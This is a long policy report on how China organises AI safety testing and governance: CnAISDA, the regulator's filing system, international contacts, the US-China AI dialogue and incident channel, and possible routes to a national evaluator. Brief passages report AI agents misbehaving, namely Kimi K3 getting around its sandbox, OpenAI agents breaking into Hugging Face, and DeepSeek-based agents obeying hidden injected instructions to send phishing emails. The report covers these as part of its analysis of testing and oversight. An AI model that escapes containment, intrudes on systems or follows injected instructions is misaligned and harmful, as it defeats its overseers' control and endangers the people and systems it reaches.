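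China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024) reports that Zeng told a seminar in Beijing that work on prevention and governance is driven by the risks each country faces and can't fully anticipate, rather than by competition for international influence. He said this on 3 September 2024, the day Beijing set up its institute under him and a few weeks before his slide at the United Nations.

His statement doesn't refute the diplomatic explanation, because it came before CnAISDA existed and concerned countries in general. He may well be describing his own motives accurately, since he has warned about extinction risks from AI for years. The experts who lobbied for an institute and the officials who approved a network needn't have wanted the same thing. Singer and colleagues also say that the network gave the leadership a way into important conversations and the scientists a platform for concerns they sincerely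 held.

### Canada, France and India

Other countries have also spread the role over existing bodies. Singer and colleagues report that Canada did so first, and that France and India followed when they announced their counterparts in January 2025, a month before CnAISDA's launch. This structure alone is no more reason to doubt China's sincerity about AI safety than Canada's or France's.

On paper, CnAISDA paid more attention to severe risks than some of its foreign counterparts. When France and India announced their institutes, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA called for early warning of catastrophic risks from AI, which put it closer to the original British institute.

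The dates don't really support the idea that China copied the three countries. Zeng was using the word "network" in June 2024 and showed CnAISDA's current Chinese name that September, months before the French and Indian announcements. Those announcements more likely helped by making the Chinese arrangement look less strange when it appeared in Paris.

The comparison shows only that choosing a network doesn't in itself mean China isn't serious. Staff and funding for the work are better evidence of seriousness. Britain gave its institute more than 100 full-time staff, while CnAISDA has no known full-time staff. Its members have staff and money, but they had both before the network existed and would still have them without it.

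### Chiefly diplomatic, or suited to the Chinese state?

One interpretation is that CnAISDA is mainly a diplomatic arrangement, as its launch abroad and meetings with foreigners suggest.

China's later diplomacy supports this reading. In September 2025, Geopolitechs expected a new world AI organisation to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance abroad, while the CAC carried on with its own system at home. The following June, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China was speeding up preparations for this body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and welcomed all parties to join (Zhao 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). No minister is known to have promoted CnAISDA in this way. CnAISDA still meets, but the government clearly gives the newer organisation more weight.

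On the second reading, China has less need for a separate institute to persuade companies to cooperate, because it already governs AI through standards and compulsory filings. The CAC can demand information that the British institute has to request. According to Sheehan, the CAC has also broadened its interests over the past two years, from political content to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of agents. The network would then reflect a division of labour in which the regulator deals with companies at home and well-connected academics talk to foreigners.

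China could have divided the work differently, as the European Union did. The EU's AI Office has regulatory powers and does almost no research, yet it represents the EU at meetings of safety institutes. China could in principle have sent the CAC, but the CAC is also the country's censor, and Sheehan thinks it has little experience of discussing technical or regulatory matters with foreign officials. Tsinghua's professors were a much better choice to represent China at these meetings.

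The two readings are therefore compatible. Diplomacy better explains why CnAISDA was created, because the regulatory system would have worked the same way without CnAISDA. The regulatory system helps explain why the government could leave the network without money or a mandate to test models, although the priority on growth probably contributed.

The second reading overstates what filings achieve if it implies that they already replace a safety institute's work. Ng pointed out that regulators could ask developers to add the risk of a model helping with biological weapons to the safety self-assessments they already submit. This would need neither a new institute nor an agreement between ministries. There is no public sign that the CAC has required it.

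## How the Chinese bodies deal with foreign institutes and governments

The main ways AI safety institutes in different countries can help one another are to share test methods, test the same model together, warn each other about incidents and recognise each other's results. Chinese bodies share some test methods, and BAAI has done a little joint testing. Incident warnings and mutual recognition of results are still plans or proposals.

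| Form of cooperation | What it requires | China's part by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Describing a test well enough for others to repeat it | Conference talks, use of British testing software, a planned exchange with the United States |
| Joint tests | The same model and questions, and a comparison of the scores | BAAI's red-teaming with Singapore |
| Incident warnings | A threshold for reporting, and someone to answer at each end | A channel agreed with the United States, few details public |
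| Recognition of results | Trust in the other country's testers | Calls for it, no known agreement |

Recognizing foreign test results is the hardest form of cooperation because a government that accepts them gives up its own test. For example, a British official couldn't rely on CAICT's anonymous ratings of coding models.

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024, without China. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. There is no public sign that China has joined, even after CnAISDA's launch.

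China mainly misses out on practice in joint testing. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, members put harmful requests to two open-weight models, one from Mistral and one from Google, in ten languages. The languages included Mandarin and Cantonese, but no mainland Chinese institute took part. Testers in such exercises have to agree on what counts as a refusal, which is difficult to do at a conference.

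The new name could make it slightly easier for China to join, since it describes technical work and a member doesn't have to call itself a safety institute. But it makes CnAISDA, which does no known testing, a less obvious representative. CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab would have more to contribute.

### Contacts with Singapore and Britain

BAAI's work with Singapore is the clearest case of a Chinese body testing models with a foreign government. BAAI apparently took part in a red-teaming challenge that Singapore's media and technology regulator ran in late 2024 for people from nine Asian countries, including China. The participants tried to get four language models to produce cultural stereotypes, in English and in their own languages. Stereotypes suit a first joint exercise because the results don't help anyone build a better weapon. For the same reason, the exercise is weak evidence of whether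 China and a foreign institute could test together for severe risks.

Britain has approached China several times. It invited the Chinese government to its 2023 summit on AI safety. The international scientific report it commissioned afterwards has a Chinese nominee on its advisory panel. The British institute met Beijing-AISI in Beijing in October 2024, and British delegates attended CnAISDA's private meeting in July 2026. None of this seems to have led to a joint test.

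The most ambitious Chinese proposal is still Zhou Bowen's. In March 2026, at the first meeting of the TC260 working group he chairs, he called for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. The official statement from that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Jiemian published as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), calls only for mutual recognition of standards. That is a more modest goal, because two countries can agree on how to run a test and still distrust each other's scores. Even within China, chatbot developers' scores under TC260's requirements aren't comparable, because each company writes its own test questions.

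Zhou's group could help by writing a standard that sets the questions, attack methods and scoring. The group can't commit the Chinese government to accept a foreign result, and there is no sign that a foreign institute has taken up his idea.

### What the Entity List prohibits

In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce put BAAI on its Entity List, accusing it of trying to acquire American technology for China's military modernisation. Anyone who wants to send BAAI goods, software or technical information covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which the department will normally refuse. The restriction also applies to American products already abroad, so a Singaporean company would need a licence to pass American chips on to BAAI.

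Under the list, Americans can still talk to BAAI's researchers, speak at its conference and download its models, and the export rules generally don't cover published research. An American tester could discuss a public benchmark with BAAI, but would need a licence to hand over an unpublished tool for attacking models. Many institutions probably avoid BAAI anyway, because that is simpler than asking a lawyer what the rules allow. Two prominent Americans, Whitfield Diffie and Andrew Barto, nevertheless spoke at its conference in June 2026.

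Another obstacle is that learning to test a model for a dangerous ability can also help a developer build that ability, as Matt Sheehan points out in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation from May 2026. A good set of hacking challenges, for example, is also good training material. Sheehan still thinks China and the United States could share fairly general information about how they test, with each side testing its own models. He thinks the United States would benefit, because Chinese companies test for frontier risks far less than American ones do. He attributes this partly to Chinese companies already having to pass so many compulsory checks that they don't add voluntary ones.

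This is a stronger case for cooperation than one based on goodwill, since people anywhere can misuse a Chinese model. But cooperation requires some trust, and there isn't much. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that Washington should combine a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. That pressure adds to Chinese suspicion. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites an opinion piece in Chinese state media that accuses the United States of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

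McGuire's approach might still work if China wants chips badly enough to make concessions on safety, but China's behaviour in 2026 doesn't suggest that it does. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, but that Nvidia had delivered none by late May. Beijing disliked the conditions, which included sending the chips through the United States for testing. In November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still complaining of a "paucity of orders".

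### Testing Chinese models without a Chinese partner

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three open-weight DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It needed no Chinese partner for the evaluation. CAISI compared the models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, all American, on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and government agencies.

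| What CAISI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Plainly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak | R1-0528 complied with 94%, American reference models with 8% |
| Agents given hidden instructions that conflict with the user's task | Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to obey them as the American frontier models |
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |

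In the second test, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment. The jailbreak gap is so large that different test questions probably wouldn't remove it. Some of the gap may be due to how the developers offer their models, since a closed model can include filters that a downloaded one lacks. The DeepSeek result is still just as worrying, because a criminal would also use the downloaded model.

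CAISI also counted how often the models repeated what it considered misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and found four times as many in DeepSeek's answers. BAAI does nearly the opposite, testing models for slander against the Party. Both governments have put political content into tests of AI models, and each would find that part of the other's results the hardest to recognise.

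In August 2026, Kimi K3 got around its sandbox during a test by the British institute. An institute working alone can write to the developer about such an incident, but Britain and China have no publicly known channel for these warnings. Foreign testers also can't get access to a Chinese model before release unless the developer allows it.

### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. That November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A second round of talks never took place, and the Trump administration at first had no interest in one.

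Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China, told ChinaTalk that the administration changed its mind in spring 2026, when Anthropic began briefing people on what its Mythos model could do. Trump visited Beijing in May, and on the 19th China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Bessent said the aim was a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

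The first round took place in the United States in September, as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. When a journalist asked about next steps on 8 October, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson referred the question to the "competent department", according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

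Putting the dialogue under the trade talks helps because He and Bessent meet often and have direct access to their leaders. But neither runs a body that tests models, and both have to divide their attention between AI safety and tariffs. A dispute over chips could also stop the safety talks, even if the testers on both sides wanted to continue.

In November, Bessent described an agenda closer to a safety institute's work. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. China would need its technical bodies for that, since trade officials can't explain how to measure whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT are the obvious candidates, but the public announcements don't name them. BAAI and CnAISDA also have no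 named role, although CnAISDA's main purpose is to represent China in discussions like these. Experts from these bodies may be advising the delegation privately.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said both favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis", but when a reporter asked what that meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. In that respect the agreement is weaker than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, though it covers much more.

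The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also called American leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

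United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round for 27 November. By December there seemed to be no public account of its results, so it is unclear whether it took place. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The incident channel

The most concrete outcome of the September summit in Washington was an agreement to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a passage from each government's text. The passages are almost identical, except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where China writes "AI", and neither defines an incident.

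If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing could easily take this for a deliberate attack unless Washington explained quickly. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, makes a similar argument for a hotline. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which shows that the scenario is realistic.

Paul Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that for the channel to work, both countries would need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

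An American agent that broke into a Chinese government website and did no damage would lead to a call under Triolo's threshold, but might not under Chan's. A low threshold would let both sides practise on harmless break-ins and learn where their controls are failing. But it would also require each country to admit embarrassing failures to its main rival, and perhaps to reveal how it detected them.

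Triolo suggests that technical staff from existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies could run the channel. CAISI would be a natural choice for the United States, but CnAISDA would be a poor one for China because a hotline needs people on duty and it has no known staff. CNCERT already does similar work for cybersecurity emergencies. As of December 2026, neither government seems to have said publicly who will staff the hotline.

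### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has put more public effort into its new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Xi promoted it in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. It is open to all countries, and its main aim is to help developing countries build and govern AI.

In a 2026 speech, Xi Jinping promised that China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, set up AI centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026). He also called for early warning and emergency response systems, and for AI to remain under human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*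 that the speech contained his first known reference to a loss of control specific to AI.

Little of this resembles the work of the safety institutes' network. The conference statement lists WAICO's aims as capacity-building, application and governance, and doesn't mention joint tests of models. Developing countries could still benefit from help with testing, because they may depend on foreign models they can't evaluate themselves. But if China provided both the models and the tests, those countries would have no independent check on either.

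Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China considers WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She finds it more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations, but wants to see a broader membership before she believes it is gaining support. The United States, Britain and the other members of the safety institutes' network have little reason to move their technical work to WAICO.

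Neither the ministry's report of Xi's speech nor the conference statement gives CAICT, BAAI or CnAISDA a role in WAICO. CAICT would probably be the most useful of the three, since it already writes standards and focuses on the everyday risks that most governments face first.

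## How China could create a body closer to a safety institute

China has people who can test an advanced model for severe risks, and a regulator that can keep a model off the market. Measured against the checklist of what a safety institute does, it still lacks four things:

- a national mandate that makes one body responsible for these tests
- staff and money reserved for the work
- agreed access to other developers' models before release
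- a rule that links a bad test result to a decision, such as delaying a release.

The last gap is the most frustrating, because the CAC already has the power to block a model.

Money is probably the easiest of the four to provide. Access is harder, but companies could grant it without waiting for the state. In October 2026 ByteDance's research unit, Seed, formed an "Alignment and Preparedness" team and began recruiting ten researchers. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed also plans to seek independent validation through academic and institutional partners. If that includes giving an outside tester access to an unreleased model, ByteDance would be doing roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do in 2024. In the essays by Graylin and colleagues, Graylin writes that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, so the state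 might also be able to ask for access as a shareholder.

According to VOA, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 Chinese model releases between 2021 and September 2026 and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, about 31 models. Companies may have tested many of the others privately, and a national testing body could at least tell the government which ones.

### What China's leaders have asked for

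At the Third Plenum, a major meeting in July 2024, the Communist Party adopted the goal of creating a supervision system for AI safety. Elmgren and Guest point out that the goal appears in a passage on large-scale threats to public safety, such as natural disasters. This suggests that the leaders were concerned about more than censorship.

In April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. At the session, Xi Jinping called for systems that monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. He called for such systems again, along with laws and regulations, in front of foreign leaders at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The guidelines of October 2026 made these systems official policy but did not settle which agencies would run them. VOA considers that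 choice one of the next tests of China's approach.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more specific in September 2026. In a magazine that the CAC publishes, he called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. He wanted a supervision platform to monitor dangers and give early warnings, stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments and faster work on laws, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

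Chen's main worries were political rumours, foreign spies, data leaks and cyberattacks on Chinese infrastructure. The Straits Times reports that he also named two American systems, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible threats. His platform might therefore mostly monitor foreign models and hostile users, and do little to test Chinese companies' models before release.

None of these leaders is known to have called for a safety institute. A monitoring system mainly detects problems in models that people already use, whereas an institute tries to find them earlier. But officials can't warn early about a dangerous model unless somebody has tested it, so a serious monitoring system would also need skilled testers.

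### Four possible routes

| Route | Who would have to decide | Who would gain authority | Who would lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA gets a secretariat and testers | Probably the NDRC, with the eight members | Tsinghua and the NDRC | Members that now control their own tests |
| CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab becomes the national evaluator | The State Council or the Party leadership, if other ministries are to accept the results | The chosen tester and its backers | Rival testers, and the CAC to some extent |
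| The CAC builds its own testing function | Mostly the CAC | The CAC, TC260 and CNCERT | MIIT and CAICT |
| A law or decree creates a new centre | The legislature for a law, the State Council or the Party for a decree | The centre and the ministry above it | Every body that does part of the job now |

These routes can overlap. The CAC could, for example, set up a testing programme and pay Shanghai AI Lab to do the most difficult tests.

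### Giving CnAISDA a staff

CnAISDA has official approval and suitable members, and foreign institutes already know it. To become more than a network, it would need a permanent office and dedicated testers, perhaps on loan from Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. The NDRC, which reportedly oversees the network, would probably have to approve this. The members would have to give up some control over what their staff test and publish.

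Finding a leader should be easy. In November 2024 Elmgren and Guest thought Andrew Yao would be the natural choice to run a Chinese institute, and he is already one of CnAISDA's leading figures. They also mentioned the heads of BAAI, Peng Cheng Lab and Shanghai AI Lab.

But staff alone would solve only one of the four problems. A CnAISDA testing team would have no more right to see an unreleased model than Shanghai AI Lab has today. Since the CAC isn't a member, the team would have no obvious way to get its findings to a regulator.

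China shows little sign of taking this route. Tsinghua promised in July 2026 that the network would continue its research on evaluations, but with no known funding. The government has given more formal attention to WAICO. On 4 November 2026 senior lawmakers reviewed a draft decision to ratify WAICO's founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026). CnAISDA has no known legal basis of that kind.

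### Naming an existing tester

CAICT could start quickly because it has a benchmark, a certificate that companies want and years of practice in organising tests. It has also argued for a national evaluation regime, which it would be well placed to run. Elmgren and Guest note that a June 2024 CAICT report compared AI to a sword of Damocles and cited Geoffrey Hinton's fear of an AI takeover to explain why China needed such a regime. MIIT could give CAICT more work on its own authority, but it couldn't make the CAC or other ministries accept the results.

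Shanghai AI Lab is the stronger candidate technically. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the essays by Graylin and colleagues, argues that researchers who train large models learn things about evaluating them that outside testers can't easily pick up. The lab also runs OpenCompass, an evaluation platform with hundreds of benchmarks. But Triolo notes that the lab is a model developer and a commercial operation as well as a research institution. Alibaba or DeepSeek would have good reason not to hand an unreleased model to a competitor. The government could reduce this problem by separating the lab's safety centre from its model-building teams, or by having the testers work on the developer's own computers.

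The evidence for this route is mixed. A second MIIT institute began work on a safety benchmark in July 2026, so the ministry hasn't settled on one tester even among its own institutes. But an export rule proposed by the Ministry of Commerce in October 2026 may create a need for official test results. It would restrict exports of core technology for very advanced models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft covers models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures including performance, usage and safety.

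CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab could compile that ranking, since the ministry is unlikely to want to base its decisions on a foreign leaderboard. But the safety criterion might discourage companies that want to sell abroad from scoring too well, if a high safety score makes a model more likely to fall under export controls.

### Building on the CAC, TC260 and CNCERT

The CAC already has much of what the other candidates lack. Its filing process lets officials test a chatbot before launch, and TC260's safety working group, WG9, links it to testers at Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and elsewhere. The CAC can also draw on CNCERT, the cybersecurity emergency team, because in 2018 China moved the centre that runs CNCERT from MIIT to the CAC.

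CNCERT could contribute experience in emergency response. When the agent OpenClaw spread through China in spring 2026, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. It then wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, according to AI Safety in China. This work doesn't show that CNCERT can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. The CAC would have to hire people for that or use Shanghai AI Lab's staff.

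China could start by changing the filing process, as Ng suggested, to add biological weapons to developers' self-assessments. WG9 could then write a standard test, and CNCERT or an outside laboratory could repeat it on the most capable models. A model that failed would not be approved. This would give the testers a mandate, access to the models and a way to influence decisions without a new law.

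The CAC seems increasingly interested in such risks. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported in a headline that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biology. This approach also fits how the CAC has worked before. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the CAC hadn't rushed to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI, and had worked through TC260 instead.

Building such a body around the CAC's filing process would have two serious drawbacks. The process covers services for the Chinese public, so it could miss a model that a company uses only internally or publishes only as downloadable parameters. The CAC is also a censor, so its testers might spend most of their time on political answers, and foreign institutes would be reluctant to share methods with them. CnAISDA could handle the foreign contacts, but it would have to persuade them that the censors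 wouldn't see everything.

MIIT would lose the most. CAICT could still test products and certify them for customers, but the results that decided whether a model could launch would come from the CAC's side.

### Creating a new centre by law

China's State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, as DigiChina noted. Two groups of scholars have since drafted proposals, one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) and the other by the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL). The first CASS draft, from 2023, proposed a national AI office to oversee the field. A 2025 update to one of these drafts added protection for whistleblowers and widened ethics reviews, according to Concordia AI.

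Both groups turned to extreme risks in early 2026. AI Safety in China describes an outline of version 4.0 of the CASS draft. This version would require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess the risk of catastrophes from loss of control or cascading failures. The same duties would apply to agents. CUPL's scholars called for frontier safety standards, early warnings, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. These duties could lead to the creation of a centre, because a regulator that receives a company's assessment needs someone who can check it. But a legislature could adopt the duties and leave the checking to existing bodies.

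Two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have made the more specific proposal. They want a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center that brings together companies, safety experts and regulators and sets common methods for judging open models. It would sort models by capability and by how far they could spread:

- Limited risk, for models with low capability or restricted distribution.
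- Medium risk, for models that have both harmful and harmless uses but whose distribution is controllable.
- High risk, for very capable models that would be a serious threat in the hands of malicious users.

Liao and Zhang don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that a jump in capabilities could change this quickly. They also say that China has no adequate way to assess the risks of open models, track their spread or monitor foreign ones for back doors.

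The proposed centre for open models suits China well because so many of the country's best models are open-weight. It would be most useful if it saw models before publication. But it would have no reason to look at closed models or at agents that a company runs internally, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. It is also only a proposal by two academics, and Geopolitechs thought in 2025 that much of the academic debate had little effect on policy.

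Work on an AI law seems to be speeding up. He Rong, the justice minister, said in March 2026 that China would accelerate its research on AI legislation that year. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the NDRC, promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, along with safety standards for a model's whole life cycle, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin. *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, an article on the Vietnamese site Báo Mới, reports that Wang also said developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get a transition period and could experiment in regulatory sandboxes, where they face looser rules under supervision.

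This is a change from 2025, when CUPL's Zhang Linghan argued in essays summarised by Concordia AI that China was moving away from a rush to pass a single AI law and towards adding AI clauses to many existing laws. She gave the road traffic safety law as an example. A comprehensive law might give someone a reason to found a national testing centre, but scattered clauses would not.

But a promise to work faster is still far from a law. The day after Wang spoke, senior lawmakers heard reports on bills about Antarctica, water and cross-border corruption, among others, but Xinhua's account of the meeting lists no AI law.

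### Creating a new centre by decree

The State Council or the Party could act sooner by decree, as they did for data. The government set up a National Data Administration in 2023 and a state-owned company, China National Data Group, in autumn 2026. The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy* explains that the administration makes policy while the company runs the business. AI safety could be divided similarly, with a ministry setting thresholds and a separate centre running the tests.

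The comparison has limits, because officials expect data to make money, whereas a testing centre would only cost money. The centre would also need advanced chips, which Chinese developers are already short of.

A decree would also have to specify which ministry the centre reports to. The NDRC would probably suit foreign partners best. If the Ministry of State Security ran the centre as part of Chen's supervision platform, the centre could access almost any model in China but would be unlikely to publish its results or share them with Britain.

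### What stands in the way

China can point to its standards as a working alternative to a safety institute. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees them, said on 24 November 2026 that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 49 of these cover particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, while the other 29 are general and include some on security and trustworthiness. Under Chinese standards, developers can also hire outside assessors, according to The Straits Times, and independent testing of open models is expected. An official could reasonably ask why the state should pay for an institute when companies can pay for their own tests. The obvious reason is that companies choose their assessors, and an assessor who fails too many models may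 lose work.

Many influential people still give growth the higher priority. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Lab and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He wanted to restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

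Gao's position supports creating a safety institute, perhaps more strongly than he intended, because a government that wants to restrict only those systems has to find out which ones they are. Xue Lan warned at the same forum that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. Another speaker, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called for mandatory incident reports. A competent national tester would make it easier to identify dangerous models and handle incident reports, without requiring China to slow down its whole industry.

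Rivalry between ministries may be the hardest obstacle, and it seems to be growing. In autumn 2026, the commerce ministry proposed controls on advanced models, the state security minister asked for a supervision platform and the NDRC took the public lead on legislation. All three would now want a say in a national institute. On the US-China talks, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through.

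### Forecasts and the most likely route

As of December 2026, China does not seem to have announced a decision to create a national institute or to name a national evaluator. Concordia AI's headlines for September and October covered export controls, draft laws and ByteDance's new team, but none mentioned such a body. The government could have decided in private.

Few researchers have published forecasts, and none of the better-known ones includes a date or a probability. In November 2024 Elmgren and Guest wrote that it "still seems plausible" that China would set up a single official counterpart to foreign institutes, which they thought might be a consortium of existing bodies. CnAISDA, launched three months later, matched their forecast in form, but it was not a body with its own expertise. In spring 2026 AI Safety in China said it was unclear whether or when a comprehensive law would appear,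 but that such a law was more likely than before to cover extreme risks.

Triolo was the most optimistic after the Shanghai conference that summer. He wrote that China had largely settled the debate over whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions, but had yet to decide how to divide the work. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment was more cautious in October, when he told Reuters that China's work on AI safety was much newer than America's and its ecosystem "less mature". Both may be right, since officials can agree on the need for testers long before China has enough good ones.

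The CAC route looks the most likely over the next year or two because it requires the fewest people to agree. It would probably produce a testing programme inside the regulator's existing system. Foreigners might take a while to notice the programme, since it would probably have no well-known director and perhaps no English name. A new centre would be better for independence and for cooperation with other countries, but the leadership would have to overrule several ministries to create one. A serious accident with a Chinese model could give the leadership a reason to do so.
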